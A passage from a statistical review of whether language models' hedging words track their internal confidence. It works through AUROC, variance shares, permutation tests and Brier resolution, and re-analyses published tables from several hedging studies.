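A comparison of individual sentences takes that scatter into account. Applied to two phrases, AUROC is the chance that a random "probably" sentence has a higher internal confidence than a random "possibly" sentence from the same dataset. Anyone who has the sentence scores can calculate it by comparing every possible pair. With only the averages and standard deviations, it can be approximated by assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve):

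AUROC ≈ Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two phrase averages, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For "probably" and "possibly" on PopQA, the gap between the averages is 0.16 and the square root is √(0.18² + 0.16²) = 0.24. Their ratio is 0.66, which gives an AUROC of about 0.75. If we pick one sentence with each phrase at random, the "possibly" sentence will have the higher confidence about one time in four.

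The AUROC is about 0.55 for "probably" and "likely" on PopQA, close to chance, but about 0.93 for "probably" and "possibly" on HaluEval. A single yes-or-no answer on whether this model's phrases differ would hide this variation.

The next table compares the measures for each dataset. The variance share is the proportion of the variation in sentence scores that lies between the six phrases rather than within them, assuming that the model uses each phrase equally often. Like AUROC, it accounts for the scatter, but it covers all six phrases at once.

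| Dataset | Mean of six averages | CV, confidence | CV, doubt | Variance share | AUROC, "probably" and "possibly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 10% | 0.75 |
| SimpleQA | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 5% | 0.64 |
| AmbigNQ | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 18% | 0.80 |
| SelfAware | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 5% | 0.60 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 2% | 0.60 |
| HaluEval | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 35% | 0.93 |
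| WNLI | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 60% | 0.97 |
| SciQ | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 23% | 0.75 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.40 | n/a | n/a |
| MMLU | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 3% | 0.66 |
| SuperGLUE | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 35% | 0.83 |

The two versions of the CV rank PopQA and SciQ in opposite orders, but the AUROC for "probably" and "possibly" is 0.75 on both. The gap between the phrases is smaller on SciQ (0.10 compared with 0.16), but so is the spread of scores within each phrase. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) points out, any transformation that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Measuring doubt instead of confidence reverses the order, but the phrases remain equally well separated because the "possibly" sentence then has the higher score 75% of the time.

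The normal approximation is reasonable for PopQA, where the averages are near the middle of the scale, but less so for SciQ. An average of 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.10 means that most scores must be at or near 1, with a tail of lower ones, which is far from a normal distribution. Suppose 86% of the "probably" scores are 1.00 and the rest are 0.70. If the "possibly" scores are split evenly between 0.975 and 0.75, the AUROC is 0.86. If 38% of them are 1.00 and 62% are 0.775, it is 0.70. Both cases match the published averages and standard deviations to two decimal places, so a new study should calculate AUROC from the actual scores.

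Using only 20 repeated answers per sentence adds noise, which also pulls AUROC towards 0.5. On PopQA, a rough correction for this noise raises the AUROC for "probably" and "possibly" from 0.75 to about 0.80. If sampling noise were the only source of error, the corrected value would measure how well the model's underlying levels of confidence separate the two phrases.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a large difference in confidence. On SuperGLUE, "probably" averages 0.94 and "possibly" 0.85. That gap is half as wide as the one on AmbigNQ, yet the AUROC is higher (0.83 versus 0.80). A user who acts on any answer with confidence above 0.8 has little reason to care about the SuperGLUE difference, so it makes sense to report the gap along with the AUROC.

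### Phrase or dataset?

"Possibly" has an average of 0.86 on SciQ, while "probably" has an average of 0.66 on PopQA. Knowing which dataset a sentence comes from can therefore be more informative than knowing its hedging phrase. To see how much more, one can split the variation among the 66 averages in Liu and Cohan's table into three parts:

- About 80% lies between datasets. The mean of the six phrases ranges from 0.52 on HaluEval to 0.93 on SciQ.
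- About 11% lies between phrases. Over all 11 datasets, "probably" averages 0.83 and "possibly" 0.68, with the other four in between.
- About 10% is interaction, meaning that the differences between phrases change from one dataset to another. The gap between "probably" and "possibly" is 0.03 on SelfAware and 0.43 on HaluEval.

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The 80% depends on the choice of datasets. Liu and Cohan deliberately chose tasks that differed in difficulty. A developer whose users all ask similar questions would find a smaller share between datasets and a larger one between phrases.

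The shares also depend on what counts as the total. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), which studies how well models judge answers in different languages, reports each factor's share of the explained variation, leaving out the residual. The 11% for phrases also leaves out the scatter of individual sentences around each average. Including that scatter lowers the share to about 6%.

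HaluEval and WNLI together account for about three quarters of the variation among phrases within datasets. Without them, about 91% of the variation is between datasets, 6% is between phrases and 3% is interaction. The average of 0.24 for "possibly" on HaluEval is odd. The question has only two answers, so a score this low suggests that "possibly" tends to accompany the answer the model gives less often. The judge model might also be treating a hedged "yes" and a plain "yes" as inconsistent. Somebody should read the sentences before treating HaluEval as the best evidence that the phrases differ.

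"Probably" has a higher average than "possibly" on all 11 datasets, which is stronger evidence of a difference than any single dataset provides. If the two phrases were interchangeable, and each were equally likely to have the higher average on any dataset, the chance of the same phrase having it on all 11 would be about 1 in 1,000. Six phrases make 15 pairs, and choosing the most striking one exaggerates the evidence, but even 15 times that chance is only about 1.5%. The evidence that "probably" and "likely" differ is weaker. They tie on four datasets, and their averages over all 11 differ by only 0.01.

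Datasets differ so much that pooling them before comparing two phrases can produce a gap that doesn't exist within any single dataset. Suppose that "probably" and "possibly" both average 0.60 on film trivia and 0.95 on school science. If 80% of the "possibly" sentences are about films and 80% of the "probably" sentences are about science, the pooled averages are 0.67 for "possibly" and 0.88 for "probably". This gap would help a program that receives the sentences without the questions, but not a user who already knows that the question is about films.

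### Sampling error and a permutation test

Even if two phrases have the same underlying confidence, their measured averages will differ somewhat. The standard error of a phrase's average is the standard deviation of its scores divided by the square root of the number of uses. With ten uses and a standard deviation of 0.17, it is 0.17/√10, or about 0.05. This is as large as the whole spread of the six averages on PopQA, so six interchangeable phrases with ten uses each could easily produce a similar spread.

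The phrases in the table probably have many more uses than that. Qwen3-32B has a mean of about 300 sentences per phrase, which would give a standard error of about 0.01 for a phrase's average. But the counts have a standard deviation of 237, so some phrases must have far fewer. Liu and Cohan don't give the count for each entry, which a reader would need to judge a gap such as the 0.03 between "probably" and "likely" on PopQA.

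Smaller gaps take many more uses to detect. A test at the conventional 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap that is about 2.8 times its standard error. With the PopQA standard deviations, reaching that 80% chance takes about 18 uses of each phrase for a gap of 0.16 and about 530 for a gap of 0.03. Distinguishing phrase accuracies of 66% and 50% takes about 145 uses of each phrase, and distinguishing 66% from 63% takes about 4,000.

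Sampling error also inflates the CV. If every phrase were right 75% of the time, chance alone would produce a CV of about 0.18 with ten uses per phrase and about 0.06 with 100. When Jiayu Liu and colleagues raised the minimum number of uses per phrase from 10 to 50 and then 100, their average CV fell from 0.198 to 0.138 and then 0.122. Noise could explain some of this fall, though the higher minimum may also have excluded rare phrases that really differed. In Liu and Cohan's data, the CV for Qwen3-32B showed no such trend, at 0.17, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.22 for minimums of 10, 20, 50 and 100. Their scores are less noisy, so the changes probably come from which phrases remained.

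A permutation test shuffles the phrase labels among the scores to show how large a gap chance would produce, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. Suppose three "probably" sentences score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70, and three "possibly" sentences score 0.75, 0.50 and 0.40. The gap between the averages is 0.27. There are 20 ways to assign three labels of each kind to the six scores, and 4 of them give a gap at least that large in either direction. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the labels don't matter, is therefore 4/20, or 0.20, and six sentences are too few to conclude that the phrases differ.

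Hundreds of sentences have too many possible label arrangements to list, so a computer shuffles the labels at random, perhaps 10,000 times, and recalculates the gap after each shuffle. The p-value is (1 + number of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles). The same method works for AUROC or the variance share.

Some details of the shuffling matter:

- Labels should stay within their dataset. Otherwise the test may detect that the model uses "possibly" more often on hard datasets, and not that the phrases differ on similar questions.
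- Sentences that depend on each other should move together. If one answer contains two sentences with "probably", or the same question appears twice, treating the scores as independent makes the p-value too small. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages* deals with a similar problem. Its models judged each response in six languages, but a response is either right or wrong whatever the language, so the six judgements add no new observations of accuracy.
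- Testing every pair invites false positives. With six phrases there are 15 pairs, and 30 phrases would make 435. One solution is to record the largest gap among all pairs after each shuffle and count a real gap as significant only if it exceeds 95% of those maximums. Gaps involving rare phrases vary more, so it is fairer to divide each gap by its standard error first.

A difference between two phrases can be statistically significant but too small to be useful. With enough sentences, even a gap of 0.01 between "probably" and "likely" would produce a small p-value, though their AUROC would still be close to 0.5.

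### When the measure is accuracy

If the questions have known answers, one can ask how well the wording separates right answers from wrong ones. A standard tool for this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. When all answers with the same wording get the same probability, the score splits into three terms:

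Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall share of right answers, and it doesn't depend on the wording. Reliability is the average squared difference between the probability assigned to each wording and its actual accuracy. The name is confusing, since a lower value is better. Resolution measures separation:

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)².

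Here nₖ is the number of answers with wording k, aₖ is their accuracy, and N is the total number of answers. The resolution is 0 if every wording has the same accuracy, and it equals the uncertainty if the wording perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Dividing resolution by uncertainty therefore gives a score from 0 to 1, the accuracy counterpart of the variance share in the table above.

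Models A and B from the first section both get 80% of their answers right, so both have an uncertainty of 0.16. Model A's answers are right 80% of the time whatever the wording, so its resolution is 0. For model B, the unhedged answers contribute 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.80)² = 0.0128 to resolution. "Probably" contributes nothing because its accuracy equals the overall average, and "possibly" contributes 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.80)² = 0.032. Model B's resolution is therefore 0.0448, which is 28% of the uncertainty.

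If readers of model B take its three wordings to mean 99%, 90% and 70%, the reliability term is about 0.021 and the Brier score is about 0.137. Relabelling the wordings with their true accuracies reduces the reliability term to zero and the score to 0.115, but the resolution stays at 0.0448.

Unlike the CV, resolution weights each phrase by how often the model uses it, so it can be low even when accuracy differs greatly between phrases. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. Despite this gap of 24 percentage points, resolution comes to only about 3% of the uncertainty, because the reported rates imply that the models hedged only about 17% of their answers. The study's AUROC, which measures how well three levels of hedging separate right answers from wrong ones, was only 0.56. Readers have little chance of catching errors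 by their wording when most wrong answers are unhedged.

Resolution is never negative, so sampling error biases it upwards. With 30 interchangeable phrases, 300 answers and an overall accuracy of 80%, chance would produce a resolution of about 10% of the uncertainty. The average resolution after shuffling the labels is the right baseline here too, and can be subtracted from the measured value.

### A recommended procedure

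1. Settle the list of phrases and the rules for merging variants before looking at any scores. Analyse the hedged answers on their own first, then add the unhedged answers as a separate category.
2. Decide what gap would matter in practice, and collect enough uses to detect it. For phrase averages, 20 uses of each phrase may be enough for a gap of 0.16, but a gap of 0.03 needs more than 500.
3. Report the number of uses, the average and the standard deviation for every phrase on every dataset, and release the sentence scores if possible.
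4. Run one permutation test on the variance share for all the phrases together, shuffling within datasets. If the result is no larger than chance would produce, don't go looking for individual pairs that differ.
5. For each pair of interest, calculate the gap and the AUROC from the actual scores, and use the largest-gap method to allow for the number of pairs. There is no standard cut-off, but treating two phrases as synonyms when their AUROC stays below about 0.6 seems reasonable.
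6. Check that the gap has the same direction on each dataset and doesn't depend on one or two of them.
7. Where there is an answer key, report resolution as a share of uncertainty, after subtracting the baseline from shuffled labels.
8. Give the CV only for comparison with earlier studies, and give it for both confidence and doubt.

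## What has been found in tested models

Two studies have compared hedging phrases one by one across many models, and they found nearly the same separation between phrases. Within a dataset, the coefficient of variation across phrases averages 0.20 both for the 13 models that Liu and Cohan tested and for the seven that Jiayu Liu and colleagues tested. The order of the phrases looks fairly stable from one dataset to the next in the 2026 study and unstable in the 2025 study, but most of this difference disappears when the unhedged answers are removed from the 2026 results.

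### Thirteen models on eleven datasets

The table below gives Liu and Cohan's main results. "Error" is the average gap between a phrase average and the internal confidence of individual sentences containing that phrase. Liu and Cohan calculated the phrase average on one set of questions and compared it with sentences from new questions, either from the same dataset or from another. "Order" is the average rank correlation of the phrases between pairs of datasets. It is 1 if the phrases come in the same order in both, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. "Hedged only" results exclude unhedged answers, which the other results count as a phrase.

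| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other dataset | CV | CV, hedged only | Order | Order, hedged only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
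| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

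In their text, Liu and Cohan report a coefficient of variation (CV) between 0.17 and 0.29, but three models in their table fall below that range: GPT-5 at 0.16 and the two Gemini 3 models at 0.08. More accurate models tend to have a lower CV (correlation −0.61), though this may only be because a high mean lowers the CV.

The error averages about 0.12 within a dataset and 0.20 across datasets. The low error within a dataset may mean that phrases are fairly stable on similar questions, as Liu and Cohan suggest, but a model with interchangeable phrases could also have a low error if its confidence varied little. For the six Qwen3-32B phrases in the previous section, assuming bell-shaped scatter, the typical error on PopQA would be about 0.13 using each phrase's own average and about 0.14 using a single average for all six, so knowing the phrase barely improves the estimate. Liu and Cohan don't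 report a single-average baseline, so the error within a dataset is little evidence of whether the phrases carry distinct levels of confidence.

The increase in error across datasets is more informative. It is largest for GPT-5 (from 0.11 to 0.26) and smallest for Qwen3-32B (from 0.11 to 0.13). GPT-5's error across datasets is the same as GPT-5 nano's and larger than GPT-5 mini's, although Liu and Cohan write that larger models in each family consistently have smaller errors.

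A phrase's level also depends heavily on the questions. Liu and Cohan calculated a second CV, which measures how much the average for a single phrase varies between datasets. In 12 of the 13 models, it is higher than the CV across phrases within a dataset. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the CV is 0.33 between datasets and 0.22 across phrases. The phrase averages tend to rise and fall with the model's accuracy on each dataset, so they partly measure how hard the questions were. This correlation is above 0.6 in seven models but only 0.07 in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

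### Removing the unhedged answers

With the unhedged answers included, order consistency averages 0.73, which suggests that most models have a rough scale of their own. But a single category with a stable place in the ranking can produce much of that figure. Suppose a model's unhedged answers always have the highest average, while its *n* hedging phrases fall in a random order on each dataset. The expected rank correlation is then

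3 / (*n* + 2).

This value is 0.25 for ten hedging phrases, 0.43 for five and 0.75 for two. A model with few phrases could therefore score very well even if its "probably" did not consistently express more confidence than its "possibly".

When Liu and Cohan repeated their analysis without the unhedged answers, order consistency fell in 11 of the 13 models, and the average dropped from 0.73 to 0.39. GPT-5 went from 0.83 to 0.33, Qwen3-32B from 0.88 to 0.27, and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.76 to 0.03, which is almost no stable order. Much of the apparent scale therefore came from the difference between hedged and unhedged answers.

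Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B don't fit this pattern. Qwen3-1.7B stayed level, at 0.77 and then 0.78, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.68 to 0.80. They are the study's best candidates for a private scale, although only the order of their phrases is stable. Llama 3.3 70B's error grows from 0.14 within a dataset to 0.21 across datasets, so a user could learn which of its phrases signal more confidence, but not how much more.

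Unhedged answers don't always have the highest internal confidence. On the same SciQ questions, GPT-5's unhedged answers average 0.74, while its answers hedged with "most likely" average 0.81.

Liu and Cohan describe the coefficient of variation (CV) as largely stable when they remove the unhedged answers. This is true for most models, but the CV rises from 0.16 to 0.25 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.14 for Gemini 3 Flash. Removing one value per dataset can hardly have such a large effect, because if the hedging phrases on a dataset have a CV of 0.25, adding any one value leaves a CV of at least about 0.18. A likely explanation is that some datasets dropped out of the average because they had only one hedging phrase left, and so no spread to measure. If so, GPT-5 has very few common phrases on some datasets, and its figures for phrase order are based on few comparisons.

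### A few coarse levels?

A low CV doesn't rule out a small number of closely spaced levels. To look for them, Liu and Cohan drew density plots (smoothed histograms) of the phrase averages, with one data point per phrase. They found several peaks within the narrow range. One peak tended to dominate in smaller models, while larger models had several of similar height. They conclude that models express a few coarse levels of uncertainty, and that larger models can express more of them. Their published plots cover Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B, which differ in developer as well as size.

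A peak means that several phrases have similar averages and fewer have averages just above or below. We would expect peaks if the model had distinct levels of confidence, but smoothing can also create them. On PopQA, the six Qwen3-32B averages range from 0.50 to 0.66. Smoothing them with a width of 0.01 produces five peaks, while a width of 0.05 produces one. Sampling error in the averages of rare phrases can also create peaks.

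Even a real peak in a density plot of phrase averages doesn't show how much the sentences using those phrases overlap in confidence. The plots also give a phrase used ten times the same weight as one used a thousand times. And they don't show whether the same phrases form the same peak on another dataset, as they would have to if the peaks were levels of a scale.

The published averages for the six Qwen3-32B phrases support Liu and Cohan's reading of that last point. "Might" and "possibly" have the two lowest averages, sometimes tied, on ten of the 11 datasets, whereas a given pair out of six would do so by chance on about one dataset in 15. Over all 11 datasets, these two phrases average 0.72 and 0.68, while "probably", "likely", "presumably" and "apparently" all average between 0.79 and 0.83. The order of those four is much less consistent across datasets. "Presumably" has the highest average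 of the four on SciQ, ARC-Challenge and SuperGLUE but the lowest on SimpleQA, HaluEval and WNLI. For these six phrases, Qwen3-32B seems to have two levels, with little reliable distinction within the upper one.

The exception is SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be difficult, where "might" has the highest average of all six. This is unfortunate because users most need reliable hedges when questions are hard.

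The average rank correlation among the six phrases is 0.66, or 0.82 without SimpleQA. Both figures are far above the 0.27 that Liu and Cohan report for all of Qwen3-32B's hedging phrases. Chance in the choice of phrases may explain part of the gap. Familiar words such as "probably" and "might" may also keep their order while others, such as "to my knowledge", change rank. Publishing the averages for every phrase would settle the question.

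The accuracy of hedged claims provides stronger evidence that hedges carry coarse levels of confidence. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) studies models that must weigh their own knowledge against a supplied text. It takes the claims that a Qwen model and a Llama model made from their own knowledge and groups them by hedge.

| Wording | Qwen: answers | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: answers | Llama: accuracy |
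|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No hedge word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

In both models, the differences in accuracy between the three hedged groups are too large to be sampling error. Unhedged answers are less accurate than those marked "confident", so the absence of a hedge is not the strongest sign of a correct answer here. Unhedged answers also make the wording less useful. The Qwen model wrote no hedge word in 67% of its answers, and in both models the wording accounts for only about 6% of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right (resolution divided by uncertainty, as in the previous section). Among Qwen's hedged answers alone, the share is about 18%.

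These results pool several phrases into each group, so they don't show that individual phrases differ in confidence. The system also has a numerical confidence score with a calibration error of only about 0.01 to 0.05. If that score influenced the wording, the models had information that an ordinary chatbot lacks.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of phrases to use, then fitted a value to each phrase so that the values best predicted which answers were right. On new questions, the fitted values separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.72 in the six combinations of model and dataset that they tabulated. Values fitted to one model's answers also worked for other models, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72 on SciQ. So the phrases carry some information about accuracy, and different models seem to share part of it.

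The individual values are harder to accept as probabilities. For GPT-4o on SciQ, "almost certain" gets 0.677, "very likely" 0.355 and "likely" 0.000. A probability of 0.000 would mean that answers with "likely" are never right. All the GPT-4o values in that comparison are multiples of 1/31 to three decimal places, which suggests that they are ranks rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If so, "likely" gets 0.000 because it ranks last, and the wide spread of the values isn't evidence that the phrases carry widely different levels of confidence.

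### Seven older models and the question of order

Jiayu Liu and colleagues used seven datasets covering general knowledge, maths, medicine and law. The table gives their accuracy results for phrases used at least ten times and for those used at least 100 times.

| Model | CV, 10+ uses | CV, 100+ uses | Order, 10+ uses | Order, 100+ uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
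| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Only 4 of the 49 model-dataset combinations included a phrase with accuracy below 10%, though this means little for yes/no questions.

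As in the 2026 study, a phrase's accuracy on one dataset was a poor guide to its accuracy on another. When Jiayu Liu and colleagues used a phrase's accuracy on one set of questions to predict its accuracy on new ones, the calibration error averaged 8% within a dataset and 18% across datasets. Asking the model for a percentage instead gave an average error of 17%. Phrases had a lower error than percentages within a dataset for six of the seven models, and a higher error across datasets for six of the seven. Even within a dataset, the error for phrases was higher when the questions covered many subjects. It was 16% on MMLU, which spans 57 subjects, and 6% on a set of medical questions.

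Jiayu Liu and colleagues found an order consistency of 0.21, far below Liu and Cohan's 0.73. Different models can't fully explain the gap, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and got 0.11 and 0.46 respectively. Without unhedged answers, Liu and Cohan's figure for this model falls to 0.18, close to the other study's 0.11. Jiayu Liu and colleagues also counted unhedged answers as a phrase, but they probably got few because they required one hedging phrase in every answer. Unhedged answers may therefore often have missed the ten-use minimum, in which case they had no effect on the order.

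The studies also average correlations differently. Jiayu Liu and colleagues took the ordinary mean over pairs of datasets. Liu and Cohan used Fisher's transformation, which stretches values near 1 before averaging and then converts the result back. For correlations of 0.95 and 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.50 and the Fisher average is 0.74. Liu and Cohan's averages will therefore tend to be higher than Jiayu Liu and colleagues' 2025 averages even if the underlying correlations are the same. Perfect correlations, which are common when two datasets share only a few phrases, become infinite under Fisher's transformation and must be capped or dropped.

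Noise is a third possible reason, because phrase accuracy is the noisier measure and random errors change the order of a ranking. But rare phrases are probably not the main problem, since order consistency stayed at 0.21 when phrases used fewer than 100 times were excluded.

Jiayu Liu and colleagues suggest that differences in difficulty disturb the order. They compared an easy and a hard set of maths problems and found correlations of 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.26 for Mistral 7B. These are low, but two to three times the models' averages over all pairs of datasets. A change of subject or question format may therefore disturb the order more than a change of difficulty.

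### Do rare phrases matter?

In the 2025 study, all seven models had a lower CV when the cutoff for including a phrase was 100 uses rather than ten, and GPT-4o's halved. The phrases these models used most were even closer together in accuracy than the headline figure suggests.

Liu and Cohan ran the same check on five of their models, and the CV didn't fall consistently:

| Model | 10+ uses | 20+ uses | 50+ uses | 100+ uses |
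|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Order consistency also barely changed, but Liu and Cohan included the unhedged answers in this check, so it doesn't show whether the order of the hedging phrases alone is more stable among common ones.

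Llama 3.1 8B's CV goes from 0.18 at a minimum of 50 to 0.25 at a minimum of 100, yet Liu and Cohan report the same mean and standard deviation of sentences per phrase at both minimums, which should mean that the same phrases passed both filters. Either one of the tables contains an error or the figures come from different runs. If the runs differ, a gap of 0.07 between two models' CVs may not reflect a real difference between them. The check doesn't include GPT-5, and its sentence counts are the same at all four minimums, so the filter would have removed none of its phrases.

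### Newer models

As of early December 2026, a search had found no phrase-by-phrase tests of models released after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show no sign of improvement, with a CV of 0.07 and an order consistency of 0.12 among its hedging phrases. Some later work tests newer models on related questions.

*Wrong with Confidence* tested five models. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, compared with 71% to 83% for the other four. But the study sorted wording into only three levels, and the middle level combined "likely" with plain statements. It therefore can't show whether those two carry different levels of confidence, let alone whether "likely" differs from "probably".

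Terranova and colleagues included Qwen3.5 models, but converted each hedge into the probability that readers assign to it. Yona and colleagues report that the leading models of spring 2026 typically had faithfulness scores between 0.5 (no relation between wording and internal confidence) and 0.7, but that measure also depends on how people interpret hedges. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) also covers frontier models, but tests how they interpret probability words, not when they use them.

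## Why the averages crowd together

A model's phrase averages can be close together because the study's method obscures a real difference between the phrases, or because the model's choice of phrase depends little on its confidence. A better study would reveal the difference in the first case, but only changing the model would create one in the second. The published averages alone can't show which explanation is right, because several different causes produce the same narrow range. But each cause should also have other effects, and most of these are easy to check for.

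### Measurement: easy questions

If a model is nearly certain of almost every answer in a dataset, the average confidence for each hedging phrase falls just below 1, which leaves little room for the phrases to differ. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect.

Liu and Cohan reply to this kind of objection that confidence spans 0 to 1 in most tasks and that this range doesn't predict the CV. That doesn't rule out a ceiling, because a range depends only on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring sentences. If one sentence in 1,000 scores 0, a sample of 5,000 has a 99% chance of containing at least one, and the dataset then appears to use the whole scale.

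Confidence scores can therefore span the full range even when very few are low. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 sentences score 1.00 and the other 50 have scores from 0 upwards that average 0.50. The model uses four phrases 250 times each and sorts its sentences perfectly, so all 50 lower-scoring sentences get its weakest phrase. That phrase still averages 0.90, because its other 200 sentences score 1.00. The other three phrases average 1.00, so the CV of the four averages is about 0.04. The CV would rise to about 0.25 if the model used its weakest phrase only for the 50 lower-scoring sentences.

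The lack of correlation between range and CV is weak evidence too. The range is close to 1 for nearly every model, so it varies too little to predict much. With 13 models, a correlation also has to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The share of sentences with a confidence below 0.8, for example, would better measure how much doubt a dataset contains.

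The same problem affects Liu and Cohan's finding that more accurate models separate their phrases less. Suppose a model's three phrases average 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and a better version has exactly half as much doubt about every sentence but chooses its phrases as before. The averages become 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75. The CV falls from 0.23 to 0.10, which looks like a loss of separation, but the CV of the doubt stays at 0.54 and the AUROC for any two phrases doesn't change. The correlation of −0.61 between accuracy and the CV is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.87 to −0.09 even if one treats models from the same family as independent. Calculating the AUROC for all 13 models would show whether the more accurate ones are worse at choosing phrases.

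Ceiling effects also appear when models state their confidence as a number. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On classification tasks, they averaged the ratings and the probabilities that the models gave to their chosen answers for each combination of task, model and prompt, then compared the two averages. These were weakly correlated (0.26) for base models, which have learned only to continue text, and uncorrelated (−0.005) for instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. The tuned models' probabilities were often close to 1 and their ratings close to the top of the scale, which left little variation to correlate.

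A ceiling can't fully explain the crowding among hedging phrases, because Qwen3-32B's averages are still close together on PopQA and SimpleQA, where they lie near the middle of the scale. To check for a ceiling in another model, one can repeat the analysis using only questions on which that model's repeated answers often disagree. One set of repeated answers should be used to select these questions and another to score the sentences. Otherwise, chance disagreements will affect both the selection and the scores.

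### Measurement: compulsory hedging

Liu and Cohan's prompt required a hedge even on easy questions, although they describe it as asking for one only when the model is uncertain. The models hedged some answers even when their internal confidence was high. Qwen3-32B wrote that "it is likely that" the gas in carbonated drinks is carbon dioxide, even though its repeated answers all agreed. It also wrote that it was "reasonably certain" that the diaphragm is the main muscle used in breathing, with an internal confidence of 0.95.

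The effect of compulsory hedging on the averages depends on which phrases the model gives to answers it would otherwise leave unhedged. Suppose a model would normally leave 800 of 1,000 answers unhedged, with an average confidence of 0.98, and use "probably" for 100 answers averaging 0.70 and "possibly" for 100 averaging 0.40. If a prompt forces it to hedge everything, and it divides the 800 sure answers equally between the two phrases, the average for "probably" rises to 0.92 and for "possibly" to 0.86, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06. If it instead puts all 800 under "probably", the gap grows to 0.55. Compulsory hedging therefore causes crowding only when the model attaches its weaker phrases to answers it is sure of. Qwen3-32B seems to do this, since even "possibly" averages 0.86 on SciQ.

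The instruction to hedge may also change what an unhedged answer means. In ordinary use, a model might leave out a hedge because its confidence is high. When the prompt requires a hedge, an unhedged answer is a failure to follow the instruction, which has no obvious connection to high confidence. This could be why GPT-5's unhedged answers on SciQ have a lower average than its "most likely" answers.

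How often models hedge depends heavily on the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions. About 5% of answers to ordinary prompts contained an expression of certainty or uncertainty, compared with about 65% when the prompt asked for one. Most of the phrases in a study like Liu and Cohan's might therefore never appear in everyday use of the same model.

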